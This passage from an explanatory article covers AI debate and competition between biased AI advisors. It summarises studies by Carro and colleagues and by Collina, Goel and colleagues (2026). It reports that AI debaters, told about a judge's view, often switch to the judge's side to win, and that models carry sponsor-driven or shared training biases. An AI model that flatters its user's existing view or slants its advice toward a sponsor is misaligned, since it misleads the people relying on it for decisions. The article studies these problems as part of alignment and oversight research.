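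The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. When the researchers repeated a question with different debaters, the judge chose the same side in 78 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the format. If the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs, they would tend to win when defending those beliefs, however well they argued. The debaters don't seem to have argued badly for the side they disagreed with, because another AI model, which compared individual arguments without knowing who believed what, rated the arguments against a debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant.

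Opposition may disappear if AI advisors can choose their own side. Carro and colleagues told each model about a judge who disagreed with it, then asked it to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed their position when they knew nothing about the judge. Caring about the decision gives an advisor a reason to contradict the judge when she is wrong, but an advisor that cares only about winning has a reason to tell her what she already thinks.

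### Competition between biased AI advisors

Opposition can also come from companies with different interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company and inclined to recommend that company's drug. They ask when competition between such advisors can serve her as well as a perfectly aligned advisor would.

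In their model, the user chooses an action a, and the result also depends on a fact y that she doesn't know. Her payoff is u(a, y), and advisor i's payoff is Uᵢ(a, y). The main assumption is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every possible fact

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The condition is that some weighted average of the advisors' payoffs matches the user's to within ε, apart from a constant. In other words, her payoff lies in or near the *convex hull* of theirs, which is the set of all weighted averages of their payoffs. No single advisor has to want what she wants, and she doesn't have to know the weights.

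If one committee member wants a budget b higher than the legislature does and another wants it b lower, they meet the condition exactly, because the average of their quadratic losses is the legislature's loss plus b². The condition fails if both members want more than the legislature does, because no average of two upward biases is zero.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the effect of competition with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and both lawyers know which ones.

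| Verdict | Judge's payoff | Prosecutor's payoff | Defence lawyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendant convicted | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Innocent defendant convicted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guilty defendant acquitted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent defendant acquitted | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is always the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, which is twice their average. Halving her payoffs doesn't change her preferences, and the condition holds once they are halved.

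Without advice, the judge convicts everyone and is right 67 per cent of the time. Suppose each lawyer commits to a rule for what he will tell her, without considering what the other lawyer will do. The prosecutor tells her nothing, because she already convicts everyone. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. When he says it, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the example assumes that she acquits when undecided. She therefore acquits everyone he calls innocent, and is still right only 67 per cent of the time.

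This is not stable once the lawyers take each other into account, because the prosecutor's average payoff is 0.67 and he could double it by revealing who is guilty. More generally, the judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs, so if she is worse off than she would be with the whole truth, at least one lawyer must be worse off too. That lawyer can do better by revealing everything. So if neither lawyer has a reason to change his rule, the judge is right every time.

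Collina and colleagues' first theorem extends this argument. If a perfectly aligned advisor could tell the user enough to choose the best action, then in any equilibrium between the biased advisors, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε lower than it would be with the aligned advisor.

The second theorem is for a less strategic user, who honestly tells the advisors what she currently expects from each action and is more likely to choose actions that look better, but doesn't always choose the best. Her information and theirs must also overlap, so that each is worth less to someone who has the other. In equilibrium, she loses at most 2ε plus one amount for her remaining uncertainty and another for her imperfect choices. Her uncertainty shrinks as the conversation gets longer, but possibly very slowly. Even with two actions and an ε of zero, the theorem guarantees her a payoff within 0.2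 of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1, only after more than 10²⁴ rounds. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show this.

In the third theorem, the user tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. Her payoff is again at most 2ε lower than with a perfectly aligned model, whatever the user and the advisors know. A company whose model she rejects still cares what she decides, so if every model left her with a payoff below this bound, at least one company would gain by offering a better one.

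Collina and colleagues then tested whether a combination of biased models can match a person's preferences. They wrote 100 variations of one prompt, such as an instruction to rate films like an average viewer, and had an AI model rate films and ethical scenarios with each. The best weighted combination had about a quarter of the squared error of the best single version on films, and about half on ethics. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single version, so the biases didn't cancel out by themselves. The ethics test is less convincing because the "human" opinions came from the same AI model with the original prompt. But the best combination also matched real people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

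In simulations of small markets where up to six advisors competed for the user, her payoff never fell below the level the theory guarantees. In most cases, she gained significantly when a second advisor joined the first.

### When all the models err in the same way

Companies may try to build models whose goals match their users' goals and which fail in different ways. If the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, a large enough group of models will meet the condition. But with ten possible actions, ten possible facts and an ε of 0.1, Collina and colleagues need 415 models to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of meeting it. There are only a few leading developers, and their models' errors are unlikely to be independent if the developers use similar data and training methods.

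Consulting more models doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose every medical model was trained on ratings from patients who like to leave with a prescription, so its utility for prescribing any drug is 0.2 higher than the doctor's. Competition can remove each model's bias toward its sponsor's drug, but every weighted average of the models' utilities still contains the extra 0.2 for prescribing something. The smallest possible ε is then 0.1 however many models the doctor consults, so she may end up 0.2 worse off than with an aligned advisor.

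Shared mistakes about the facts are a separate problem. Collina and colleagues assume that everyone starts with the same correct beliefs about how likely different facts are, so their theorems do not cover models that have all learned the same falsehood. Debates between two copies of one model have the same weakness, because if neither copy knows about an important study, neither can show it to the judge.

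Carro and colleagues gave some members of AI judging panels true beliefs and others false ones, then had the members discuss the case after a debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted members who had started with true beliefs gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who had started with false beliefs gave up the wrong answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, outvoted members gave up right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong answers 27.8 per cent of the time. The members of the mixed panels also had different personalities, so the improvement may not come from the variety of models alone.

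### What users know about an AI advisor

AI systems fit some of the economic models' assumptions better than people do. A developer can decide what to reward a system for, whereas a head teacher has to take her colleagues' preferences as given. A company also largely fixes its system's behaviour before anyone uses it, much like an advisor who commits to a rule for his reports before learning the facts. But Collina and colleagues expect models of cheap talk to become more relevant as AI systems start to adapt to users over time.

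Most of the economic models also assume that the decision-maker knows her advisor's bias, and even those in which the bias is uncertain assume that she knows how likely each possible bias is. A doctor may know which company sponsors a medical AI model, but training can also give a model leanings that its developer neither intended nor noticed. Users may then have to rely on what other people tell them about the model.

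In a 2026 experiment, telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party made it less persuasive. Discounting what the chatbot says is sensible if the warning is true and the chatbot's claims are hard to check. But a false warning can have the same effect on anyone who believes it, so a politician could make an accurate chatbot less persuasive just by calling it biased. By Calvert's logic, the warning should also make the chatbot more persuasive when it agrees with the person's party.

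In the models, decision-makers also draw the right conclusions from what they hear. Rahman and colleagues tested this by comparing how confident their judges were with how often they were right, using the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says she is 50 per cent sure gets 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so they did only slightly better than that person after debates and worse after consultancies.
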